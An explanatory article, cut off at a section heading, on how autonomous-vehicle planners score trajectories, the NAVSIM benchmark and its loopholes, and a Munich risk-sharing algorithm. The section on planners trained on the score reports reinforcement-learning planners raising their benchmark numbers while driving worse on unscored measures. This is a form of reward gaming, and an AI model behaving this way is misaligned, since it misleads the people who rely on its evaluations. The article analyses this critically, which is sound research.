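# Optimal driving by autonomous vehicles when road users' goals conflict

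## What it means for a vehicle to optimise

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with nobody on board responsible for steering or braking. Its software identifies surrounding objects using cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), then controls the vehicle's movement accordingly. The part of the software that chooses the next movements is called the planner. Most planners are optimisers, which means they score possible movements and choose the one with the best score. "Optimal driving" therefore has an exact meaning for an engineer, but it is relative to the scoring formula, which a person wrote or a computer learned from data.

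What a vehicle optimises matters because road users (passengers, drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and road workers) want different things. Saving a passenger a few seconds may make another driver brake slightly, and a car that gives way to everybody holds up the people behind it.

### How a planner works

A planner compares candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point, and it covers only the next few seconds. An objective function gives each trajectory a score. Some engineers write this function as a cost to minimise and others as a reward to maximise; *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as the same thing with the sign reversed. Weights in the function set how much one goal counts against another, such as a smooth ride against quick progress. Constraints are separate from the function, and the planner rejects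 any trajectory that breaks one, whatever its score.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe a planner whose steps are unusually easy to follow. It first predicts where other road users will be by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. One component then generates fifteen trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane, and proposes the best one. A neural network proposes another. The planner discards either proposal if it would lead, within two seconds, to a collision for which the vehicle would be at fault. It scores the proposals that remain, and the vehicle follows the best-scoring one. If neither remains, the vehicle brakes hard in a straight line.

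A vehicle follows its chosen plan only briefly before planning again. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) simulates a planner that works out a sequence of actions, executes the first and replans a tenth of a second later. Frequent replanning makes rough predictions tolerable. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the next plan takes that into account. The planner also treats speed as both a goal and a constraint. The penalty grows as the vehicle's speed departs from that of the surrounding traffic, while the legal limit is a constraint. The vehicle therefore follows the local driving norm (what drivers in a place expect of each other, whether or not the law requires it) only up to the legal limit.

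Commercial systems have a similar outline, as far as their makers describe them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes software that predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories and passes them to a separate onboard validation layer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Neither document gives an objective function or any weights.

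### Where the objective comes from

In the oldest approach, an engineer writes the cost function from a list of things to avoid. *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) defines the cost of changing lanes as a weighted sum of safety, comfort and travel efficiency. A trajectory is optimal under this method if no other trajectory the planner considered has a lower cost. Anyone can read the formula, but the weights are hard to set because no driver can tell an engineer how many metres of clearance a second saved is worth.

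One way around this is to search for the weights. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen textbook planners and tuned their weights by random search on one dataset, keeping the weights that gave the lowest sum of the collision rate and the distance from what a human driver had done. When the planners were run in a different simulator with their weights unchanged, nine of the sixteen outscored a learned planner that used the same picture of the road. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner. But one family of designs, with weights from the same search, barely accelerated from its starting speed and completed little of the route. Those weights had scored best in the search, which did not measure whether the car reached its destination.

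Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so "optimal" means closest to the record. The planner learns unwritten driving norms from the data, and presumably bad habits too. *SimWAM* (2026) notes that the method confines a planner to behaviour that somebody demonstrated and reflects the quality of the driving only indirectly. Errors also compound, a weakness that *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) mentions among others. A small error takes the vehicle to a position that no recorded driver was in, where the planner has no example to copy and makes further errors.

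A compromise between these methods keeps the engineer's list and takes only the weights from human drivers. Sun and colleagues did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people drive almost optimally by some cost *C* of their own. The probability of a trajectory is taken to be proportional to exp(−*C*), so trajectories become exponentially less likely as their cost rises. The computer then looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. These weights describe how those drivers traded safety against speed, but they don't show whether the drivers should have made that trade-off.

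Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error in simulation to maximise a reward that its designers define. Optimal here means the highest expected total reward over many simulated drives, and the planner may achieve it with manoeuvres that no human showed it. This training can improve a planner greatly. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier methods failed every route in a simulated test of long routes, even after large-scale imitation, and that reinforcement learning improved its own planners on every measure. Waymo, which once relied heavily on records of human driving, also trains its driver with rewards and penalties in simulation.

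However, the reward is again a list of things to want or avoid, and rewards are easy to get wrong. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive well instead of the results of driving well. One reward penalised changing lanes. That penalty is usually sensible, but it discourages a vehicle from moving over to leave room for an erratic pedestrian.

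In practice, developers combine these methods. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, present a planner that selects from a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories. A hand-designed filter penalises trajectories that leave the road or hit a detected object. A network first trained by imitation scores the trajectories on collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving, and reinforcement learning then refines its choices. The developers acknowledge three limitations. The planner cannot make a tight U-turn, because the set contains none. Its ride may be rougher than a human driver's, because the planner does not score comfort. It can also run a red light, because the labels used to train its scoring omit the state of traffic lights.

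### Best by the formula, best in the time available, best for people

A trajectory through a red light can thus be optimal, in the sense that it scores best by the formula. Knox and colleagues point out that if the reward omits an outcome people care about, a perfect optimiser will be indifferent to it. This matters when interpreting high scores. On nuPlan, a widely used simulation test built from recorded drives, the planner of Le Large and colleagues scored 95.56 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, while the human drivers in the recordings scored 93.53. The scores alone do not establish why the planner scored higher. It may have driven better than the humans, or the humans may have been attending to something the test does not measure. It surely also helped that the researchers modelled the planner's objective function on the test's scoring rules.

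No planner on a real road finds even the best trajectory by its own formula. It finds the best of those that it generated, judged against a forecast, in a fraction of a second. Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much the first of these limits matters. They took a planner that considered 15 trajectories, all following the current lane, and added others that moved to neighbouring lanes. With 60 trajectories its score on a set of 80 difficult scenarios rose from 42.0 to 63.7. The scoring rule had not changed; there was simply something better to choose. (Sixty trajectories that all kept to the lane scored only 43.0, and on ordinary scenarios the larger mixed set did slightly worse than the original 15.)

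When Distelzweig and colleagues gave several planners the true future movements of everyone else, the planners hardly improved, and one planner's score fell from 37.3 to 25.1 on the difficult scenarios. Removing forecasts altogether made all of them worse on those scenarios. Planners probably need some idea of what others will do, but current designs make poor use of more accurate forecasts. Computing time also limits planners. Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. It also finds that models that reason about images in language are too slow for real-time control.

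More computing power and better forecasts would bring a planner closer to the best trajectory under its formula. This would bring it closer to the best trajectory for the people affected only if the formula already included them and weighted them properly.

### A left turn across oncoming traffic

This example and its numbers are invented. An autonomous vehicle with one passenger is about to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right. Four people are queuing behind it, and one car is approaching. The planner can choose from three collision-free trajectories. The vehicle can wait until the car has passed, creep forward so that the oncoming driver eases off, or go at once and make that driver brake hard. Waiting delays the passenger and each person in the queue by 12 seconds, creeping delays them by 6, and going at once causes no delay. On a scale from 0 to 10,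 the braking imposed on the oncoming driver is 0 if the vehicle waits, 2 if it creeps and 10 if it goes at once.

Let the objective function be a cost:

cost = total delay in seconds + *w* × braking

where *w* is the weight on braking. A weight of 1 means that one point of braking counts as much as one second of one person's delay. The lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Whose delay counts | Weight on braking | Wait | Creep | Go |
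|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger only | 0.5 | 12 | 7 | **5** |
| Passenger only | 1 | 12 | **8** | 10 |
| Passenger only | 4 | **12** | 14 | 40 |
| Passenger and queue | 4 | 60 | **38** | 40 |

With only the passenger's delay in the formula, the vehicle goes at any weight below 0.75, creeps between 0.75 and 3, and waits above 3. Each choice is optimal at its weight. The last two rows have the same weight, and each manoeuvre affects the oncoming driver equally in both. The vehicle creeps instead of waiting because the formula now includes the delay to the four people already in the queue. Including them multiplies both thresholds by five, to 3.75 and 15. Counting more people can also favour waiting. If three more cars follow the oncoming one and each has to brake just as much, the totals become 160 for going, 62 for creeping and 60 for waiting, so waiting again has the lowest total and is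 optimal.

Efficiency alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should wait, go or creep. Economists call an option Pareto-optimal when no other makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. All three options pass this test. Waiting passes because either alternative makes the oncoming driver brake, and going passes because either alternative delays five people. Creeping passes because going would be worse for the oncoming driver and waiting would be worse for everyone else. The test does rule out a fourth manoeuvre that delays everybody else by 12 seconds and still makes the oncoming driver brake by 2, since waiting is better for that driver and no worse for anybody. But ranking the other three requires weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

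A constraint can remove an option, but the designers still have to judge where to set it. Forbidding any manoeuvre that imposes more than 5 points of braking rules out going at every weight, so the vehicle creeps even at a weight of 0.5. A plain weighted sum can also pass over a compromise that many people would prefer. If creeping imposed 6 points of braking instead of 2, it would remain Pareto-optimal, but with only the passenger's delay counted, the vehicle would not choose it at any weight. Going would have the lowest total below 1.2, and waiting would have the lowest above 1.2.

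### Whose interests, and whose weights

The first question to ask of any vehicle said to drive optimally is whose interests its formula includes. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and the wider society among those with a stake, and expect the right balance between them to vary from place to place. Actual formulas often include fewer of these interests. Hang and colleagues give the other driver a cost function covering safety, comfort and efficiency, but their planner uses it to predict how that driver will respond. The cost that the autonomous vehicle minimises does not include the other driver's comfort or lost time. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) goes further and computes a separate score for each stakeholder, with a threshold below which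 no score should fall.

Planners also differ in who set their weights. Le Large and colleagues chose the weights for their planner themselves. Look used a random search, but first chose what the search would reward. Sun and colleagues derived theirs from recordings of drivers who did not know their driving would be used as a model. At Waymo, an automated evaluator called the Critic grades the driving for safety, legality, smoothness and comfort, and the company decides what counts as a fault.

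## A published score for good driving: the NAVSIM benchmark

Companies rarely publish the objectives behind their vehicles' driving, but academic researchers publish the formulas they use to rank planners. One widely used formula comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that a team from the University of Tübingen, Nvidia and several other institutions released in 2024. Its first competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams. Researchers have since begun to use the score as an objective function too, training planners to maximise it.

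### How the score works

NAVSIM takes its scenes from about 120 hours of recorded driving on real roads. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner receives camera images, lidar data if its designers want them, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows that trajectory with no chance to replan, while everyone else repeats the movements in the recording. The score for the scene runs from 0 to 1, though papers usually multiply it by 100:

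score = no at-fault collision × staying in the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A planner's result is its average over roughly 12,000 test scenes.

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2024) defines the terms. The collision term is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one inanimate object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise. The vehicle counts as causing a collision if its front strikes anything, if it hits something stationary, or if a collision involves its side while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane. The drivable-area term is 0 if any corner of the vehicle leaves the road. Both terms multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero, however much progress the vehicle makes. At each step, the scorer projects the vehicle's motion forward in a straight line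 at constant speed. The time-to-collision term is 0 if any projection leads to a collision within 0.9 seconds, and 1 otherwise. The comfort term is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and a few similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving.

Progress is the only term that varies continuously. It is the distance the vehicle covers along its route, divided by an estimate of how far it could safely go. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won a 2023 competition on nuPlan. PDM-Closed searches among fifteen trajectories, much as the planner of Le Large and colleagues does, but here it is given every road user's exact position.

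A vehicle that covers 60% of the reference distance and does everything else right scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83. One that covers the whole distance comfortably but comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A vehicle that makes no progress, but is safe and comfortable, also scores 0.58. The formula therefore penalizes a near miss as much as not moving, and an uncomfortable ride as much as falling 40% short of the reference distance.

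The weights come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 competition, not from asking passengers or other road users. *NAVSIM* defends them by noting that the top three entries in its own competition kept their places when every term had the same weight. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't show whether a near miss should lower the score as much as standing still.

### Who the formula leaves out

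Other people count in the formula almost entirely as things not to hit. A vehicle can pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare and still score 1, because its path, extended in a straight line, never meets the cyclist's. A gap of one second before a collision counts the same as a gap of ten. If the vehicle holds people up, it loses points only for its own lost progress, no matter how many people it delays. In the left-turn example, the queue of four behind the vehicle would make no difference to the score.

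Recorded traffic cannot react to the vehicle, which affects the score differently depending on where the other car is. If the vehicle turns across an oncoming car whose driver would have braked in reality, the recorded car keeps coming, the two collide, and the scene scores 0. But if the vehicle moves in front of a car approaching from behind and the recorded car runs into its rear, the score does not necessarily drop, because the vehicle is not at fault and the time-to-collision term ignores objects behind it. The designers chose this approach because a replayed driver cannot slow down for a vehicle that brakes earlier than the human did, and it would be unfair to blame the planner for that. *NAVSIM* acknowledges the drawback that what happens behind the vehicle hardly affects the score.

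The 2024 formula also has no term for traffic lights, stop signs or driving on the wrong side of the road. Dauner and colleagues left out traffic lights because the data often wrongly showed human drivers running red lights. The scoring software records wrong-way driving but doesn't count it in the score.

### When a planner outscores a human

The human drivers in the test scenes scored 94.8. They had 100 for collisions, the drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. They lost points almost entirely because they drove less far in four seconds than PDM-Closed calculated was possible. Yet PDM-Closed, the planner that sets this standard for progress, scores lower than the humans by the same formula, at 89.1 according to *Driving on Registers* (2026).

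The humans' perfect safety marks are also less impressive than they look, because the designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. A single failure on collisions, the drivable area or time to collision brings the score well below that, so no scene with such a failure could remain. On the unfiltered training and validation scenes, the humans scored 90.9. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the failures to faulty labels, such as an inaccurate box around an object, but the filter presumably removed some real driving mistakes too.

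Planners have since caught up with the human drivers. The best of the existing designs that *NAVSIM* tested in 2024 scored 84.0, and the winner of its competition scored 91.3. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eight planners in detail in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, and the highest-scoring, DriveSuprim, had 93.5. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report 94.8 for DrivoR, the planner that *Driving on Registers* introduced, and 94.9 when a search procedure called TOAD is added to look for better trajectories. That 0.1 difference is too small to be meaningful, since the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 when the NAVSIM team trained one design three times from different random starting points.

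A score this high is a real achievement. The scenes are not easy, since driving straight on at constant speed earns only 20.6, and a planner working from sensors now gets through nearly all of them without hitting anything. But a planner can match the human total while driving in a way few passengers would choose. One that covers the full reference distance in every scene but causes a serious collision in one scene out of twenty would score 95, which is higher than the humans. DriveSuprim shows a milder form of this trade-off. It made more progress than the humans (91.3 against 87.5) but lost 1.4 points on the collision term, where they lost none.

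The human drivers also weren't trying to score well. They were driving the recording cars to a destination, and a driver who slows down for a pedestrian who might step out loses progress under this formula and gains nothing. They were whoever happened to be at the wheel, so comparing a system with them is different from comparing it with the idealised careful driver that some safety standards use.

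### More rules, and an excuse for breaking them

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of NAVSIM that fills several of these gaps. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the new formula and its weights. The formula adds driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights to the two terms that multiply everything else. It also adds lane keeping to the weighted average and replaces the old comfort measure with two new ones, one of which checks whether motion is consistent between consecutive plans. The new terms in the average each have a weight of 2, so its denominator is now 16. As a side effect, a near miss now lowers the score by 5/16 (0.31) instead of 5/12 (0.42).

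The test also has a second stage. The planner sees synthetic images from positions near the end of the human's four-second drive, up to two metres to either side, and has to plan again from there. This checks whether it can recover from a small error. Other vehicles no longer just replay their recordings, because a simple rule-based model makes them slow down for the vehicle under test. That is more realistic, but in the left-turn example it shifts the burden to the oncoming driver, who would have hit the turning vehicle and can now brake in time. The formula still has no term for that driver's braking, so the vehicle may turn at once without losing points.

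Cao and colleagues also exempted planners from penalties for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same recorded scene. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. The exemption also protects planners from labeling errors that make some human drivers seem to break rules they followed. *CLOVER* (2026) writes the exemption as a formula in which a term becomes 1 if the human scored 0 on it and otherwise keeps the planner's score.

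This exemption lets a driving norm override a written rule. If a delivery van blocks the lane and everyone passes it on the wrong side, a benchmark should not favour a planner that waits behind the van forever. But the exemption depends on what one driver did on one occasion. If the recorded driver happened to wait, a planner that passes the van very carefully can lose every point for the scene. If the recorded driver crossed the line out of impatience, the planner may cross it too, and go further. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that wrong-way driving gets full marks for less than 2 metres, half marks for 2 to 6 metres and zero beyond that. Read literally, the exemption applies only when the recorded driver scored zero, so it excuses nothing if that driver went 4 metres on the wrong side, but any distance if the driver went 7 metres.

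An audit by Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a more serious failure. They wrote a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. On their computer, with the software that NAVSIM's documentation specifies, this planner scored 79.6 and the human drivers scored 74.0. A numerical fault threw both the planner's simulated car and the replay of the human's drive kilometres off the road. The human therefore failed almost every rule about where to drive, and the exemption excused the planner from those same rules. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the planner scored 13.3 and the humans 88.9.

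The fault, rather than the exemption, triggered this result. With a different numerical method and the exemption still in place, the blind planner came last again. But the case shows how much the exemption depends on the human recording. This bug gave full marks for failures, whereas an ordinary bug in the simulation would have lowered everybody's score and somebody would have noticed.

### Planners trained on the score

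Zhu and colleagues first measured how much the 2024 formula penalizes wrong-way driving. They shifted trajectories that followed the route sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speeds the same. In 42 matched pairs, the shifted trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compared planners before and after optimising them for the score. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a planner trained by imitation, and the figure after it is for the same design after reinforcement learning. All figures are out of 100. The last two columns come from a separate closed-loop test, in which the vehicle replans every half second and its earlier movements affect what it meets next.

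| Planner | 2024 score | Lane keeping | Closed loop, with a simulated controller | Closed loop, exact playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive (larger) | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

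Both versions of ReCogDrive gained about four points but became worse at keeping to their lane and to the correct direction. Their planned paths also wobbled more. The comfort term did not reflect this wobble because it is computed from the simulated car's motion after a controller has smoothed the planned path. Comfort also hardly separates planners, since the comfort check failed in only 0.14% of the cases that Zhu and colleagues evaluated. In one scene, a visibly zigzagging plan from another reward-trained planner, DiffusionDrive v2, scored 97.9, while the human driver scored 87.8.

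The closed-loop columns are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning helped all four planners when a simulated controller steered the car along the planned path, but it made three of them much worse in exact playback, where the car follows the plan precisely. In playback, Qwen-Drive ran off the road 26 times before reinforcement learning and 111 times after it. Its plans repeatedly included a later slowdown, which the next plan replaced with a higher speed. The improvement therefore depended on the simulated controller, which the planners' designers may not have thought of as part of the objective. Zhu and colleagues could not isolate which part of the controller's smoothing was responsible. Real cars also have controllers, so playback is arguably the less realistic test, and these results do not show that the trained planners would leave a real road.

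"Exploitation" may be too strong a word for some of this, because a planner trained on a formula that ignores direction may get worse at direction only because nothing in the formula maintains it. NoRD is a counterexample. It started from a lower score, had more to gain, and improved on almost every measure, including the ones the formula ignores. The fuller formula reveals the difference. On the official two-stage test of the second version, the changes for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were too small to distinguish from zero, while NoRD rose from 17.8 to 25.7.

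### Whether a high score predicts good driving

NAVSIM's designers built it as a less compute-intensive substitute for closed-loop simulation, so they compared the two. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both. The two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. They had to drop the traffic-light and lane-keeping terms and one comfort term because the closed-loop simulator could not score them, so the agreement is little evidence about the rules that the second version added. Many of the planners were also simple, and ranking a crude planner below a good one is easier than ranking several good ones.

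Wang and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, used published results for stronger planners to compare NAVSIM's 2024 score with the score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, but they had complete figures for only eight planners. Progress alone predicted the closed-loop order fairly well (0.83), and the collision term did so much less well (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, too narrow a range for the low correlation to show that avoiding collisions matters little.

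SafeDrive had the best collision and drivable-area marks of the eight planners and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is plausible but doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures measures slow driving separately. In the stricter version, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50. Two instances of slow driving (0.49) therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A closed-loop test simulates driving better than NAVSIM does, but its score also comes from a formula that somebody wrote. Agreement between the two scores shows that a planner does well under both sets of weights, neither of which takes much account of the people outside the car.

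### What companies have disclosed

Among these planners, Qwen-Drive, which bears the name of Alibaba's Qwen models, comes closest to having a disclosed training objective. Zhu and colleagues report that its reward uses NAVSIM's three averaged terms, with weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort, and adds a reward for staying near the path that the human drove. NAVSIM itself gives progress and time to collision a weight of 5 each, so extra progress can at most offset the penalty for a near miss. With weights of 6 and 4, and setting aside the reward for staying near the human's path, a near miss increases the total reward whenever it gains the car more than two-thirds of the reference distance.

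No score this detailed is available for the vehicles that carry paying passengers. The qualities on which Waymo's Critic grades driving do not include progress. A car that stayed parked would do well on all of them, so the training must reward progress somewhere. Waymo's accounts do not specify how large that reward is, whether a trajectory is penalized for making another driver brake, or whether the weights are the same in every city. Tesla does not appear to have published its weights either.

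This limits what people can conclude from watching the vehicles. Waymo's cars have become more assertive in San Francisco, but when one edges into a gap, an outsider cannot tell whether the company decided that saving the passenger time justified making another driver brake, or whether the planner learned the manoeuvre from recordings of human drivers who routinely do it.

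## A planner designed to share risk fairly: the Munich algorithm

NAVSIM's formula treats other people mainly as obstacles to avoid, and Waymo does not disclose how its vehicles weigh one person's safety against another's. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out the objective function of a planner from the Technical University of Munich that does this weighing, and they released its code.

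Public debate about the ethics of autonomous vehicles has often centred on the trolley problem, in which somebody will die and the only choice is who. The Munich group regards such dilemmas as the extreme case of something vehicles do all the time, which is to move risk from one person to another. Geisslinger's dissertation on the project, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the example of a vehicle driving between a truck and a cyclist. The vehicle's position in its lane determines how risk is divided between its passengers and the cyclist. Driving closer to the truck puts the passengers in more danger, because the truck is so much heavier, but driving closer to the cyclist endangers the cyclist.

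### How the planner calculates risk

The planner starts by generating candidate trajectories. It varies the speed and sideways position that the vehicle should reach in two seconds' time, and joins each combination to the vehicle's present state with a smooth curve. It repeats the whole procedure ten times a second. For every trajectory it calculates a separate risk for each road user:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if the collision happens

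Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, using up to two seconds of past movement, the positions of others nearby and a map of the road. The network outputs a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner works out how much of that spread overlaps the space its own vehicle will occupy at the same moment. The calculation leaves out errors in detecting objects or steering the vehicle. Geisslinger notes that the spread extends beyond the edge of the road, to places where a car could not be, so the planner underestimates the probability of a collision on the road.

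Harm depends first on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner uses the formula

change in A's speed = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

Suppose a car weighing 1,520 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 80 kilograms at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner converts this change into harm with a second formula:

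harm = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × change in speed − *c*ₐ))

The designers estimated the constants from American crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*ₐ reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The result is the probability of a serious injury, meaning level three or higher on a standard medical scale. The risk to a person is therefore roughly the probability that this vehicle will seriously injure them in the next two seconds.

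The harm model leaves out property damage and ignores people's age and sex. The designers also had to correct the crash data. In the reports, impacts on the driver's side did more harm than impacts on the passenger's side, but only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's seat is often empty. Without a correction, the planner would have treated a crash into the passenger's side as less harmful, so the designers made the two sides equal in the model.

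Each trajectory now has a series of risks for each person, one for each moment of the two seconds. The planner keeps the highest rather than adding them up, because the chance of hitting a cyclist now and the chance of hitting the same cyclist a tenth of a second later are not independent. The drawback is that a trajectory that briefly passes close to a cyclist gets the same risk as one that stays equally close for the full two seconds.

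### A ceiling on acceptable risk

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories the vehicle cannot physically follow, those that lead to a collision in the plan, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid trajectories. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectories. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore softer than a true constraint, since the vehicle may exceed it when no valid trajectory is available. In that case, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

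Geisslinger demonstrates the ceiling with a vehicle stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. With no ceiling, the planner ranks overtaking trajectories best, because the penalty for driving below the target speed outweighs the risk and grows as the vehicle slows down. With a ceiling of one in ten million, those trajectories become invalid and the vehicle stays behind the scooter, without any explicit rule about overtaking or safe distances. But when Geisslinger shortened the planner's horizon from two seconds to one, it could not assess the risk of overtaking properly.

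A ceiling also has drawbacks for people other than the scooter rider, since the passengers and anyone queuing behind arrive later. A ceiling of zero would stop the vehicle from driving, because every trip carries some risk. Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend a number for public roads. They point out that governments already accept some risk in exchange for mobility whenever they set a speed limit. They suggest the safety of present human drivers as a first indication of where the ceiling should be, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

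### The four terms of the risk cost

If there are valid trajectories, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, mobility and comfort. The risk part has four terms, where *n* is the number of road users and each *w* is a weight:

risk cost = *w*_B × average risk + *w*_E × inequality + *w*_M × worst harm − (*w*_B / *n*) × responsibility

Average risk is the sum of everybody's risk divided by the number of road users, *n*. The designers call this utilitarian term the Bayes principle. By itself, it would allow a high risk to one person as long as the risk to others fell enough. The inequality term counters this by averaging the differences in risk between every pair of road users.

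Worst harm is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is. The designers took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. This term leaves out probabilities, which are usually tiny, so it would far outweigh the other terms if left unadjusted. The planner therefore raises it to a power of at least 1, since powers above 1 shrink any number between 0 and 1.

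The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a number *r* and adds up the results. This number is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always less than 1. The main of three grounds for responsibility is breaking a traffic rule, which the planner checks by calculating the area that each road user could legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's legal area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. People in motor vehicles also carry a small responsibility that grows with the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road. Finally, responsibility depends on who could have acted to avoid the collision, so a driver who runs into the car in front is usually responsible.

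The 2022 preprint misprints this formula. It subtracts average risk from itself, which would remove that term, although the text describes subtracting responsibility. Geisslinger's dissertation gives the formula as above. It also divides the responsibility term by *n*, which is essential. With the division, a person's risk counts in the average at (1 − *r*) times its normal weight, which is always positive. Without it, in a scene with ten road users, anyone whose *r* was above 0.1 would have a negative weight, and the average-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the vehicle for endangering that person.

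The algorithm considers responsibility partly because pedestrians may learn to step in front of autonomous vehicles, knowing that the vehicles will stop. But a planner cannot tell why somebody is in the road, and Geisslinger and colleagues themselves contrast a careless pedestrian with one running from an attacker. Similarly, a driver who swerves to avoid something the vehicle's sensors cannot detect may appear to be breaking a rule for no reason, and the planner would then give that driver's safety less weight. The designers have not set values of *r* for particular offences.

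### An invented choice between trajectories

The following example uses invented numbers, with risks much higher than those the planner usually handles. A vehicle with one passenger is passing a cyclist. In this example, the worst possible harm is the same on every trajectory and nobody bears any responsibility, so only average risk and inequality matter.

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Inequality |
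|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.0175 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

Between A and B, B has the lower average risk, because it makes the passenger much safer and the cyclist only somewhat less safe. The cost of B is 0.0175*w*_B + 0.025*w*_E, and the cost of A is 0.02*w*_B. A therefore has the lower cost when the equality weight is more than a tenth of the average-risk weight, so even a modest concern for equality is enough to protect the cyclist here.

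Now suppose that the cyclist has ridden through a red light and the planner assigns an *r* of 0.5. The cyclist's risk counts half as much in the average, and the planner now chooses A only if the equality weight exceeds a fifth of the average-risk weight. A designer who sets *r* decides how much of a person's protection to take away for an offence.

The equality term can make the planner choose trajectory C over B, even though C is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. C is therefore not Pareto-optimal when B is available. If B and C are the only options, the planner chooses C whenever the equality weight is more than half the average-risk weight. This choice is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality, that it seems perverse to make one person worse off when nobody benefits. The threshold is the same however many road users are present, because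 raising the lowest risk reduces inequality twice as fast as it increases the average. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all their principles equally in the tests they reported in 2022, so their equality weight was above this threshold.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

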